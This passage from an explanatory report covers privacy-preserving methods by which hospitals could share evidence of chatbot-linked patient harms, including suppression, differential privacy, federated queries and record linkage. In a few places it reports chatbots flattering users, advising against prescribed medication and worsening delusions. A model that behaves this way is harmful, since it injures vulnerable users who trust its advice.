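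Less exact dates make both the patient and the faulty version of the AI harder to identify. A report dated only "2025" wouldn't show whether a patient had used the overly agreeable version of GPT‑4o that OpenAI began withdrawing that April. The hospital could name the version instead, but if it was available for only a few days, its name would reveal the approximate date.

The order of events is easier to preserve. *A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses*, a collection of accounts of deaths, hides the year but keeps the rest of the date, so researchers can still measure the time between events. Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep the year but requires it to remove the day and month. The hospital can still show the order of events by counting days from the patient's first use of the chatbot.

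Structured fields remove the most text. They work well for counting problems that developers already know about but are much worse for discovering new ones. *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information* (Polepalli Ramesh, Belknap and colleagues, 2014) notes that narratives in the FDA's drug reports often contain details about severity and cause that the structured fields lack. A form for the London case might list ChatGPT and mania without showing that the evidence of the chatbot's role is much stronger for the patient's refusal of treatment than for his mania. A box for "advised against prescribed medication" would solve this, but someone would have to know about the problem to add the box.

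**Synthetic reconstruction** can mean training a model on real notes and having it write new ones. This is useful for developing software, but the model may copy identifiers from the real notes or lose the exchange that caused harm. For a single case, it is better for a clinician to write a conversation about an invented patient and check that it produces the same fault. The doctors in the bromide case did something similar when they asked ChatGPT their own question about chloride.

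A reconstruction gives the developer a test it can run without connecting a hospital diagnosis to an account. The developer might still find the patient if it searched for similar conversations, but the test wouldn't show which user had become ill. The main weakness is that the writer has to fill in what the hospital doesn't know, such as whether the man with bromism said he was asking about food. A conversation that lasted a week is also hard to recreate, and the developer can't test a reconstruction on a model it no longer runs.

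An invented conversation can't show that the test is based on a real injury or how serious the injury was, so the hospital should state both separately. If the developer can't reproduce the fault, the hospital can ask the patient to authorise sharing the original conversation.

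## Reporting small counts of rare harms

A hospital that can't safely share a case report may still be able to share a count. Reporting that 11 patients' delusions worsened after they used a chatbot reveals much less about any of them than a case report would. But very small counts can still disclose a diagnosis, so statisticians often withhold numbers that cover too few people, a practice called small-cell suppression.

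### How a count of one can disclose a diagnosis

The Government Analysis Function, which advises statisticians across the UK government, gives the example of a table of women in a small area who claim benefits. Only one is aged 16 to 24, and she claims sickness benefit. Anyone who knows that a particular young woman there claims a benefit can learn from the table that it is sickness benefit. Similarly, a neighbour could learn from a hospital's table of chatbot harms that the only patient over 70 had psychosis.

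A count of two is risky because each person may be able to identify the other. The risk also depends on population size, since one case in a whole country is usually much harder to trace than one in a village.

Organisations set different thresholds, and one of the stricter rules covers US Medicare and Medicaid records. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that researchers can't publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figure that lets a reader work one out. They couldn't report that 4% of 200 patients had advanced cancer, which reveals a count of 8, or that a study began with 2,000 patients and ended with 1,993, which reveals seven exclusions. Analysts at the Chronic Conditions Warehouse, which gives researchers access to these records, reject any output with a count from 1 to 10.

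The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) sets the threshold at ten, with some exceptions. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, which covers research on a platform for analysing NHS records, tells researchers to withhold counts of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. When the platform withheld only counts up to 5, the true count behind a published 5 had to be 6 or 7. Now the lowest published count is 10, and the true count could be anything from 8 to 12.

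The Danish study of psychiatric notes withheld counts below 5. It sorted its 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use into ten categories and gave numbers for only three: delusions (11), suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The table applies each threshold to those results.

| Source of the threshold | Counts withheld | Danish categories that would keep a number |
|---|---|---|
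| ResDAC, for Medicare and Medicaid data | 1 to 10 | Delusions |
| Arkansas Department of Health | 1 to 9 | Delusions |
| OpenSAFELY | 1 to 7 | Delusions, rounded to 10 |
| The Danish study | 1 to 4 | Delusions, suicidality or self-harm, eating disorders |
| Government Analysis Function, mainly for small populations | 1 and 2 | Those three and at least one more |

### Hidden numbers that a reader can work out

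Withholding a small number achieves little if a reader can recover it by subtraction. In this invented table, a hospital has withheld the number of patients under 30 who came to harm after using a chatbot, because that number is below 5.

| Age | Harm recorded | No harm recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | withheld | 96 | 100 |
| 30 or over | 12 | 888 | 900 |
| Total | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |

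A reader can work out the withheld 4 by subtracting 96 from 100 or 12 from 16. To prevent this, the hospital has to withhold other numbers that would be safe on their own, which statisticians call secondary suppression. In a two-by-two table that shows all its totals, a reader can calculate the other three cells from any one, so the hospital has to withhold all four. The number of young patients harmed could then be anything from 0 to 16. But readers could no longer see that the rate of harm was 4% among patients under 30 and 1.3% among the rest, which may be what a developer most needs to know.

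Merging small groups can work better than withholding their counts. In one of ResDAC's examples, 2,690 patients had a procedure, of whom 94 were aged 80 to 84 and six were 85 or over. A researcher could withhold both numbers or publish a single count of 100 patients aged 80 or over. Both options reveal the same information, but the single count is easier to read.

Subtracting one table from another can also reveal a small count. OpenSAFELY gives an example in which one table lists eight people aged 21 to 30 with heart disease and another lists seven men of that age with it, so exactly one woman has it. Repeated reports create a similar problem. If a hospital's running total of chatbot harms rises from 12 to 13 in a month, someone who knows a patient admitted that month may guess who the new case is. Suppression doesn't prevent this kind of comparison, so the Government Analysis Function recommends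 keeping a log of everything already released.

### The withheld numbers in the Danish study

The Danish researchers also published their total, which narrows down the counts they withheld. They gave each patient one category, so the ten counts must add up to 38. The three published counts account for 22 patients, which leaves 16 for the other seven categories: mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, other symptoms, ADHD-related symptoms and unspecific stress.

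Each of these counts was below 5 and presumably at least 1, since the researchers listed the category. They also listed the categories from most to least common. There are 120 ways to choose seven numbers from 1 to 4 in descending order, allowing repeats. Only 10 of them add up to 16:

- 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1
- 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1
- 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1
- 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1
- 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1
- 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1
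- 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2
- 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1
- 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1
- 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2

If the researchers kept the withheld categories in descending order of count, mania's count must be 3 or 4 because it comes first, and unspecific stress's count must be 1 or 2 because it comes last. Otherwise, a reader can't draw either conclusion.

This arithmetic narrows down the counts, but someone who learns that three or four of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients had mania that a chatbot may have worsened still can't tell which patients they were. The same calculation would be more worrying for a small clinic, where staff or neighbours might know most of the patients.

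### Pooling counts before suppressing them

Suppression can hide a rare harm completely if each hospital applies it separately. At the Danish rate of 38 cases among 53,974 patients, a site with 5,000 psychiatric patients would have about 3.5 cases on average over a similar period, and 20 such sites would have about 70 in total. If cases occur independently, about 72% of sites would have fewer than five, so only five or six of the 20 would publish a number. More than half of the cases would be missing from the published figures. Under the Medicare threshold, probably no site would publish a number other than zero.

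The results are worse for a particular type of harm, such as delusions. Each site would expect about one patient with delusions, and all 20 together about 20. The chance that at least one site would have the five cases it needed to publish a count is only about 8%. A developer could therefore read 20 hospital reports and find no count of delusions above zero.

The solution is for each site to send its exact count to a trusted intermediary, which adds the counts and applies the suppression threshold only to the combined figures. Totals of 70 cases overall and 20 cases of delusions would pass even Medicare's threshold. There would probably be six or seven cases of mania, enough to publish under the Danish threshold but not under Medicare's.

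The intermediary has to see the small counts, unless the hospitals use technology that adds them up without revealing each hospital's count. The total also has to include more than two hospitals, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

If hospitals can't pool their counts, they can at least publish a range. The UK Health Security Agency's *Data management in official statistics policy* (2026) allows ranges such as "1 to 4" in place of a withheld number. In the example above, about 14 of the 20 sites would report that range for all chatbot harms combined. Readers would then know that nearly every site had seen at least one case, but not the exact total.

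### Broader categories and rounding

UKHSA prefers to redesign a table by combining age groups, areas or years rather than suppress small counts, because this leaves the underlying counts accurate. The Danish researchers could have merged their seven small categories into one group of 16, a total that readers can already calculate. But a developer looking for a problem with mania would not find it in a group that also included anxiety and ADHD.

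Combining counts from several years is especially unhelpful for chatbots. UKHSA gives three-year totals as an example, but a developer may replace its model several times in that period, and a short-lived fault would be hard to see in the total. Combining counts from several hospitals over a shorter period would usually be more useful.

UKHSA's next option is rounding to the nearest 3, 5 or 10. Rounding to the nearest 5 would turn the Danish count for delusions into 10. It would also turn a count of 1 or 2 into zero, so the first cases of a new harm could disappear. The Government Analysis Function chose not to round a table of stillbirths among twins because too many of its cells would have become zero.

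OpenSAFELY's rounding method avoids this problem. Zero stays zero, any count from 1 to 6 becomes 3, and any count from 7 to 12 becomes 9. In the Danish table, the count for delusions would become 9 and the other nine counts would become 3. Readers would know that each harm had occurred, but not whether it had affected one patient or six. Rounding would also hide some small changes between monthly reports, although a change from 3 to 9 would show that the count had passed 6.

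These methods can also make totals inconsistent. The rounded Danish categories would add up to 36, while the total of 38 would round to 39. Controlled rounding can make the figures add up, but it requires specialist software.

### Differential privacy

Another approach is to add random noise to a count. One simple version randomly adds 1 to each count, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged. UKHSA generally avoids this version because it considers it more destructive than the methods above and harder to explain. Differential privacy also uses noise, but it sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

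The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one person's record. A method M of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives patients more protection. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) also gives a looser version of the definition, which adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

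For counts, a common way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number x from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero:

p(x) = (ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|x| / Δ)

Here Δ is the most that one person's record can change the result. If each patient counts as no more than one case, Δ is 1, and the chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). Setting this chance to 5% gives t = ln(20) / ε, so when ε is 1, the noise stays within about 3 of zero in 95% of draws.

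That much noise is tolerable for the Danish total of 38, which would usually come out between 35 and 41. But a count of 3 would usually come out between 0 and 6, so a reader couldn't tell whether the hospital had seen no cases or six. Boston University's *Lecture 3* uses the same calculation to estimate the share of people with a disease in a dataset of a million, where the noise makes almost no difference.

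Shoham and Ligett show the same contrast in data from real medical studies. In an aspirin trial with about 11,000 people in each group, 189 people taking a placebo and 104 taking aspirin had heart attacks. With ε at 1, noise increased the width of the confidence interval for the relative risk only slightly, from 0.264 to 0.273. In a much smaller tuberculosis trial, four patients died in the streptomycin group and 14 in the control group. Noise increased the width of the interval for that trial's odds ratio, which compares the odds of survival, from about 14 to an average of about 1,100.

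They argue that privacy protection does the most damage where the evidence was already weak, and the original interval in the tuberculosis trial was very wide. This defence is reasonable when the goal is to measure the size of an effect, but less reassuring when the goal is early warning of a new harm, because every new harm starts with only a few cases.

Hospitals should pool their counts before adding noise. With ε at 1, if each of 20 sites adds noise to its own count, the error in the total will stay within about 12 in 95% of draws. If a trusted intermediary instead adds noise once to the total, the error will usually stay within 3. For a total of 20 patients with delusions, an error of up to 3 still leaves a usable count.

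Noise can also distort how counts are distributed across hospitals or regions. *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms* (2026) uses bird flu cases in US states as an example. A noisy table may be fairly accurate for each state but still give a biased picture of how many states have no cases, one case and so on. With a new chatbot harm, hospitals with no cases might appear to have some.

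Removing unusual patients' records before adding noise is unlikely to make the results more useful. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) tested this on averages and on methods for grouping similar records, and found almost no settings in which it helped. For chatbot harms, the unusual patients may also be the ones investigators most need to find.

### Repeated questions and the privacy budget

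Noise that protects a patient in one answer may not protect them if the hospital answers the same question many times. If the hospital added fresh noise each time, a reader could average 100 answers and get very close to the true count. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total privacy limit to a money budget that the designer must divide among the questions. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so two answers at 0.5 use as much of the budget as one answer at 1.

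Suppose a hospital publishes its running total of chatbot harms every month for a year and splits a total privacy budget of 1 equally among the 12 reports. Each report gets an ε of 1/12, so its noise would stay within about 36 in 95% of draws, compared with 3 for a single report that used the whole budget. With that much noise, even a count of 38 would be nearly useless.

The hospital could avoid most of this problem by publishing only new cases each month, so that each patient is counted once. But the Danish cases averaged only about one a month, far too few to stand out from noise of up to 3. The hospital could instead publish one figure a year, which would be more accurate but might arrive long after the developer had replaced the model. There are more efficient ways of accounting for repeated releases, but the hospital still has to decide which questions most need accurate answers.

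Public health researchers have already had to deal with this kind of noise. The US Census Bureau announced in 2018 that it would apply differential privacy to statistics from the 2020 census. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) explains that this worried researchers who use census populations to calculate local disease rates, because the noise is proportionally larger for small populations. A hospital considering differential privacy can consult *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST.

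### Who can see the exact counts

Every method described here makes the first few cases of a harm harder to see, and those cases could give a developer an early warning. Public health bodies partly address this by using different rules for publication and investigation. Public Health Wales' *Small numbers publishing guidance* doesn't apply to operational uses of data such as controlling an outbreak. Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) lets staff give unsuppressed counts to a local or tribal health department that requests data for its own area.

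Some bodies also allow exceptions when they publish. OpenSAFELY will consider releasing a small count if it is important to a study's conclusions, offers significant public benefit and carries a very low risk of disclosure, but it expects such requests to be rare. The UK's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health used to suppress any result linked to fewer than five people, but its *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards* replaced that rule with an assessment of each case.

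A health department could handle chatbot harms similarly, collecting exact counts from hospitals but telling the developer only that patients in more than one hospital had refused antipsychotics on a chatbot's advice, without giving the number of patients or naming the hospitals. The exceptions for health departments are a poor model for sending exact local counts to the developer, because it may hold the patients' chats and could use a small count to narrow its search for those patients.

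The developer may not need the exact number of patients harmed. A description of the advice they received will usually help it find the fault more than a count would. The department could warn the developer after the first well-documented case and publish a count once there are enough cases to do so safely.

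## Analysing and linking records without moving them

Counts can show that a harm occurs, but not whether patients who used a chatbot did worse than similar patients who didn't. To find out, researchers have to compare individual records, and because the harm is rare, they need records from many hospitals. Federated analysis lets them do this without copying the records into one place. The researchers send a query to each hospital, which runs it on its own data and returns only the results.

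### How a federated query works

Most federated systems follow the same steps:

1. Each hospital converts its data to a shared format, so that a diagnosis or prescription appears in the same column with the same code everywhere.
2. Researchers write one program for that format.
3. Each hospital runs the program on its own computers.
4. Software or trained staff check that the output doesn't reveal anything about individual patients.
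5. The hospitals return their results, and the researchers combine them.

The FDA's Sentinel System monitors the safety of drugs and other medical products this way. According to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*, health care organisations keep their own billing and medical records, run a program that an operations centre sends them, and return de-identified results. Neither the FDA nor drug makers have direct access to the records, but drug makers can run similar studies through a Reagan-Udall Foundation programme, which could be a model for AI developers. Sentinel covers 138.7 million people whose records are still being added to (Sentinel Initiative, 2025).

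OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an international research network whose members convert their records to a format called OMOP. *Characterizing OHDSI Evidence Network* (Blacketer, 2025) reports that OHDSI's Evidence Network had 44 databases from 26 partners on four continents in April 2025. Three-quarters of the databases held electronic health records, and most of the others held insurance claims.

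DataSHIELD is software that any group of hospitals can install. A researcher types a command, each hospital's server runs it, and the researcher receives only summary statistics. For many analyses, this gives exactly the same answer as pooling the records. Suppose 10 patients at one hospital stayed 12 days on average and 30 at another stayed 8. The hospitals need to send only their patient counts and their totals of 120 and 240 days for the researcher to calculate the overall average of 9 days.

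In *DataSHIELD*, Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe software that checks results automatically. By default, it blocks any table in which a non-empty cell covers fewer than three patients. Each hospital can change this threshold, but researchers can't. They note that studies of rare diseases may need a threshold of 1, which gives no protection.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS records, relies more on people to check results. Researchers write their code using invented data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code inside the data centres of the companies that already store GP records, and at least two trained checkers review any results the researchers want to take out. OpenSAFELY reports that most reviews take less than a week. It also logs every run publicly, so anyone can see what researchers have asked.

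The platform's designers chose this approach because they don't think replacing names with codes is enough to protect patients. In a national set of records, someone could find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for facts that are already public. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) says the platform covers 58 million patient records, though data from one of the two main suppliers was temporarily closed to researchers in January 2026 because of a funding dispute or delay.

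### Safety findings from federated data

In 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A Sentinel study of 2,243,138 people with diabetes from ten data partners compared those starting a GLP-1 drug with those starting another type of diabetes drug (FDA, 2026). It found no increased risk of intentional self-harm. Trials involving 107,910 patients also showed no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss drugs.

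A federated study can also support a suspicion of harm. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (2025) examined whether semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, was linked to a rare form of optic nerve damage. It used 14 OHDSI databases covering 37.1 million people with diabetes, including 810,390 new users of semaglutide. Those users had 14.5 cases per 100,000 person-years, too few for most single hospitals to study. In comparisons of the same person on and off the drug, the rate was 1.32 times as high on it (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.54). Most comparisons with people taking other drugs were inconclusive.

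Comparing people with themselves at different times could also suit studies of chatbots, since it removes the effect of fixed differences between users and non-users, such as a family history of schizophrenia. But people may use chatbots more as they become ill, and this method wouldn't correct for that. It also requires dates of use. Both drug studies could rely on prescription or pharmacy records for these, but such records don't show when a patient used a chatbot.

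### An invented query across ten hospitals

Suppose researchers want to know whether people with a first episode of psychosis are more likely to return to hospital if they had been using a chatbot. Ten hospitals each prepare a table with one row per patient. One column shows whether notes from the first admission describe chatbot use, and another shows whether the patient returned within six months. Each hospital runs the same program and sends back four numbers, and the combined results look like this:

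| Notes from the first admission | Patients | Returned within six months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe chatbot use | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Don't describe chatbot use | 3,920 | 980 | 25% |

Patients with recorded chatbot use were 1.4 times as likely to return, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.03 to 1.90. The researchers would still have to adjust for age, drug use, earlier symptoms and differences between hospitals. They would also have to ignore any chatbot use that staff recorded only after the first admission, because patients who return have more notes in which a chatbot might be mentioned.

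The comparison group is a bigger problem, because "don't describe chatbot use" includes patients who were never asked. In the Essen survey, about 30% of new psychotherapy patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. If 30% of these 4,000 patients had used one, the second row would contain 1,120 unrecorded users. If those users also returned at a rate of 35%, the rate among true non-users would be 21%, and the real ratio would be about 1.7. But clinicians may be more likely to record chatbot use in severe cases, so 35% may be too high for users in general. The hospitals could reduce both problems by asking every patient and recording "not asked" separately from "no".

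### Finding chatbot use in the notes

Existing federated systems are best at analysing coded data, but chatbot use is usually recorded in free text. OpenSAFELY's *SystmOne primary care* states that researchers can't access free text. OpenSAFELY now covers topics beyond COVID-19, but Londonwide LMCs' *OpenSAFELY data extraction requirements* confirms that the platform still excludes free text, letters and images.

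Sentinel has started to add clinical notes. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes a newer network that links health records to insurance claims for about 25 million people. BWH Clinical and Research News' *Improving the Surveillance of Medical Product Safety* (2024) reports that the network's organised free text will let researchers use notes in large volumes, which Sentinel could not do before. Researchers could in principle search such a network for chatbot harms, though its purpose is to study medical products.

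A shared format also doesn't ensure that clinicians use the same words, so search terms that work in Denmark may not work in Tennessee. Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* proposes another search of psychiatric records, which will probably need its own list of terms. Hospitals in a federated study should therefore agree on what counts as chatbot use but adapt the search terms to local language and habits.

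Hospitals can also run a language model on their own computers to read the notes, so that no text leaves the hospital. Error rates vary widely between models. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tested several models on the records of 10,659 patients at a hospital in Calgary, Canada. The smallest model found 97% of the conditions that human reviewers had recorded, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were correct. A much larger model found 96%, and 70% of those it reported were correct.

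*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes from two US institutions. Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found 75.6% of the conditions (its recall), and 69.7% of those it reported were correct (its precision). Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed more conditions but raised fewer false alarms. Performance varied widely between conditions, so a good average score is a poor guide to how well a model would recognise chatbot use.

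All of these models are now old. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the newer gpt-oss-120B scored 0.88 on a measure that combines recall and precision, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73. Newer models would probably do even better, but a hospital should test whichever model it uses.

The hardest part may be deciding what the chatbot did. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* found that local models matched humans at extracting where a cancer had spread but did worse at judging its response to treatment. A model may similarly be good at finding a sentence about ChatGPT but poor at judging whether ChatGPT made a delusion worse. Human raters also disagree sometimes. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published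 version of the Vanderbilt study, raters agreed 86.1% of the time when sorting patients into categories.

If a hospital knows its model's error rates, it can estimate the true number of cases:

estimated cases = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the model flags 40 patients at each of two hospitals. At the first, precision is 50% and recall 80%, so the estimate is 25 cases. At the second, precision is 80% and recall 64%, so the estimate is 50. Because the same raw count can correspond to such different estimates, each hospital has to measure the model's precision and recall on its own notes and return those figures with its results.

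Precision is easy to measure, since staff can read the flagged notes. Recall is much harder to measure when the harm is rare. If a model missed 10 cases among 20,000 patients, a random sample of 500 unflagged patients would contain a missed case only about one time in four. Reviewers would do better to check unflagged patients who seem likely to be cases, such as those with new psychosis whose notes contain "AI", "app" or "online". They would still miss patients whose notes never mention the chatbot.

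### Adding up counts that nobody sees

In the invented query, the average hospital has only eight patients with recorded chatbot use, about three of whom returned, so a rule that withholds small counts could block most of the hospitals' tables. A coordinator using secure aggregation can calculate the total without seeing any hospital's exact count, which a trusted intermediary would need to see.

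Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 3, 4 and 2 cases. A and B choose 57, A and C choose 23, and B and C choose 81.

| Hospital | True count | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +57 +23 | 83 |
| B | 4 | −57 +81 | 28 |
| C | 2 | −23 −81 | −102 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

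The coordinator sees 83, 28 and −102. It can infer little about the individual counts from these numbers, but they add up to the correct total of 9 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems make numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 1,000, C would send 898 instead of −102, and the sum of 1,009 would wrap around to 9. If the hospitals choose their masks at random from the whole range, each number they send is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so the coordinator learns nothing from any one number alone.

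The method has some weaknesses. If C loses its connection after the others have sent their numbers, its masks don't cancel and the coordinator gets 111. Practical systems therefore include a way to recover missing masks. If A and B share their true counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total and learn C's. The coordinator could also learn C's count by running the query once with C and once without it.

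Secure aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find. If C enters 200 instead of 2, the coordinator can see that the total looks wrong but not which hospital made the error, so each hospital should check its count before masking it. A total can also be small enough to identify someone, so the coordinator still needs to set a minimum below which it won't publish the total.

### Federated learning and what its updates reveal

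Federated analysis produces statistics, while federated learning trains a model. The ten hospitals might use federated learning to build a better tool for finding chatbot harms in notes. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains it on its own notes and sends back the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the new version and repeats the process many times.

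The notes stay in the hospital, but each update is computed from them and can reveal some of what they contain. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and pieces of text from the model updates computed on them. Their experiments used small batches of data, and individual records are generally harder to recover from an update that averages over many. But notes about a new harm are unusual by definition, and an unusual note could strongly influence an update.

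Secure aggregation reduces this risk because the coordinator sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates, but it doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising a patient's details. Differential privacy can also limit memorisation, though the noise it adds may hide the few cases most important for training. For a first study, hospitals could avoid the problem by using an existing model and sharing only its error counts.

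Ordinary federated statistics can also leak information. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious authorised researcher could combine unusual calculations to reconstruct some individual data, though it reports no known real attack of this kind. The hospital's logs would show who had done it, but Avraam and colleagues point out that a one-step attack looks the same as legitimate research in the logs, so the software has to block any function that makes such an attack possible.

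### Matching patients to accounts

Federation combines the hospitals' records but does not link them to the conversations the developer holds. Without that link, it is hard to tell whether hospitals and developers are seeing the same people. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of AI psychosis, 0.013% of 215,712 patients, converges with OpenAI's weekly estimate for users. But OpenAI's figure is more than five times as high and, as with the Danish rate, it covers different people and a much shorter period. Linked records could show how many users flagged by OpenAI's systems ever reach a hospital.

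The hospital and the developer could start by finding the people they have in common. They might each turn email addresses into scrambled codes and compare the codes. But if both use the same public formula, the developer can scramble every address it holds and recognise any user on the hospital's list.

Private set intersection prevents this by giving each side a secret key. In one version, both sides scramble each entry in turn, and the result is the same whichever side goes first. Suppose an email address corresponds to the number 5, the hospital's key is 3, the developer's key is 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The hospital calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and the developer then calculates 10⁷, which leaves 14. If the developer has the same address, it calculates 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the hospital then calculates 17³, which also leaves 14, so the two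 sides know they have a match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the address.

What each side learns depends on who receives the matches. The table assumes that the hospital submits a list of patients with psychosis.

| Result | What the hospital learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Matches go to the hospital | Which of these patients have accounts | Usually the length of the hospital's list |
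| Matches go to the developer | Usually the length of the developer's list | Which of its users had psychosis |
| Both receive only the number of matches | How many of these patients have accounts | How many of its users had psychosis |

In the second row, the developer learns a diagnosis without seeing any medical record, because being in the overlap discloses it. The hospital could instead submit all its patients, so that a match shows only that someone was treated there, but even that would be sensitive at a psychiatric hospital or an addiction clinic.

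Sharing only the number of matches is safer, but it can still reveal information about individuals. A hospital that submits a list with one name learns whether that person has an account. Either side could also find out whether someone is on the other's list by running the comparison twice, with and without that person. The rules should therefore set a minimum list size and limit repeated comparisons. More advanced versions can calculate a total for the matched group, such as how many people had a conversation flagged by the developer's safety system, without showing who is in the group.

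### Linkage by a third party

Researchers who want to compare what a chatbot said with what happened next need to see each person's records and conversations together, so finding matches is not enough. A trusted third party can arrange this while keeping names separate from content. The hospital and the developer each send it a list of names, contact details and random codes. It matches the lists and gives each matched person a new code. The hospital and the developer then send their material to the researchers under that code.

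| Party | Names and account details | Medical records | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own patients | Yes | No |
| Developer | Its own users | No | Yes |
| Third party | Both lists | No | No |
| Researchers | No | Matched patients, under codes | Matched patients, under codes |

The third party still learns who is a patient and who has an account, so it needs a legal basis and strong security. If it asks the developer for the conversations of 40 matched users, the developer also learns that those 40 users are patients. The developer could instead provide encrypted conversations for everyone on its list and let the third party unlock only the matches, but that would mean copying the private chats of many people who have nothing to do with the study. Requesting the conversations of some unmatched users as decoys would expose fewer people but protect the patients less.

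Codes alone won't make the conversations anonymous, so the researchers should work in a secure environment and take out only checked results, as they do with OpenSAFELY or would under the European system. OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* reports that the platform has already linked GP records to outside data from clinical trials, disease registries and patients' own reports. Chat logs would be harder to check because they are long, personal free text.

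### Missing and mistaken links

Identifiers rarely match perfectly, even within health care. Sentinel has 541.5 million patient identifiers, far more than the US population, partly because people can receive a new one when they change health plans. A hospital usually has a patient's legal name and date of birth, while a chatbot account may list only a nickname and an old email address. Some people use chatbots without an account, and others have several.

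Missing links can also bias a study. Sentinel matches mothers to their babies mainly through family insurance numbers. The Sentinel Initiative notes that mothers aged 45 to 54 are more likely to have a different plan from their baby, which makes the two harder to link. In a chatbot study, patients who hide their use from relatives may be more likely to sign up with an address the hospital doesn't know, so the study would miss some of them.

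Shared accounts can lead researchers to link conversations to the wrong person's medical record. If a teenager uses a parent's account, for example, researchers might attach the teenager's suicidal messages to the parent's record. Even when an email match is correct, researchers can't tell from it who was typing. They could look for clues in the conversations, but that would mean reading more of the family's private messages. It would be better to ask the patient whether anyone else used the account and leave out conversations whose author is uncertain.

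A patient may delete a chat out of shame, or a developer may delete it under its normal retention rules, so researchers who find no conversation can't assume the patient didn't use the chatbot. The developer should report "no account found" separately from "account found but no conversation kept".

Consent would make many of these problems easier to solve. Patients could give the exact account address, explain who else used it and choose which dates to share. They could also export and donate the logs without the developer's help. But a study that relied on consent, like case reports that need a patient's authorisation, would miss many of the most severe cases, along with people who don't trust the hospital or the company. A patient also can't consent for a relative whose secrets appear in the chat.

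No published project appears to have joined clinical records to an AI developer's own logs. The closest is a study that UCSF and Stanford planned to begin in 2026, comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. UCSF (2026) reports that the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. Companies could use these markers to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The announcement mentions no developer as a partner, so the researchers may have to work with whatever logs the patients still have, without the developer's records of which model version produced each reply.

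## How medicine passes reports of harm to manufacturers

Hospitals have reported suspected harm from drugs and devices for decades without linking any databases. The FDA has been processing about six million reports a year on the products it regulates. More than two million a year concern medical devices, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. US law specifies whom a hospital must inform about a device injury and by when, but it has no equivalent rule for harm from a general-purpose chatbot.

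### One device injury from ward to database

Suppose a hospital's infusion pump gives a patient too much morphine, and she stops breathing and needs a ventilator. The hospital must report the injury to the pump's manufacturer within 10 work days of learning of it. If she dies, it must also tell the FDA. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres have the same duties, but physicians' offices don't.

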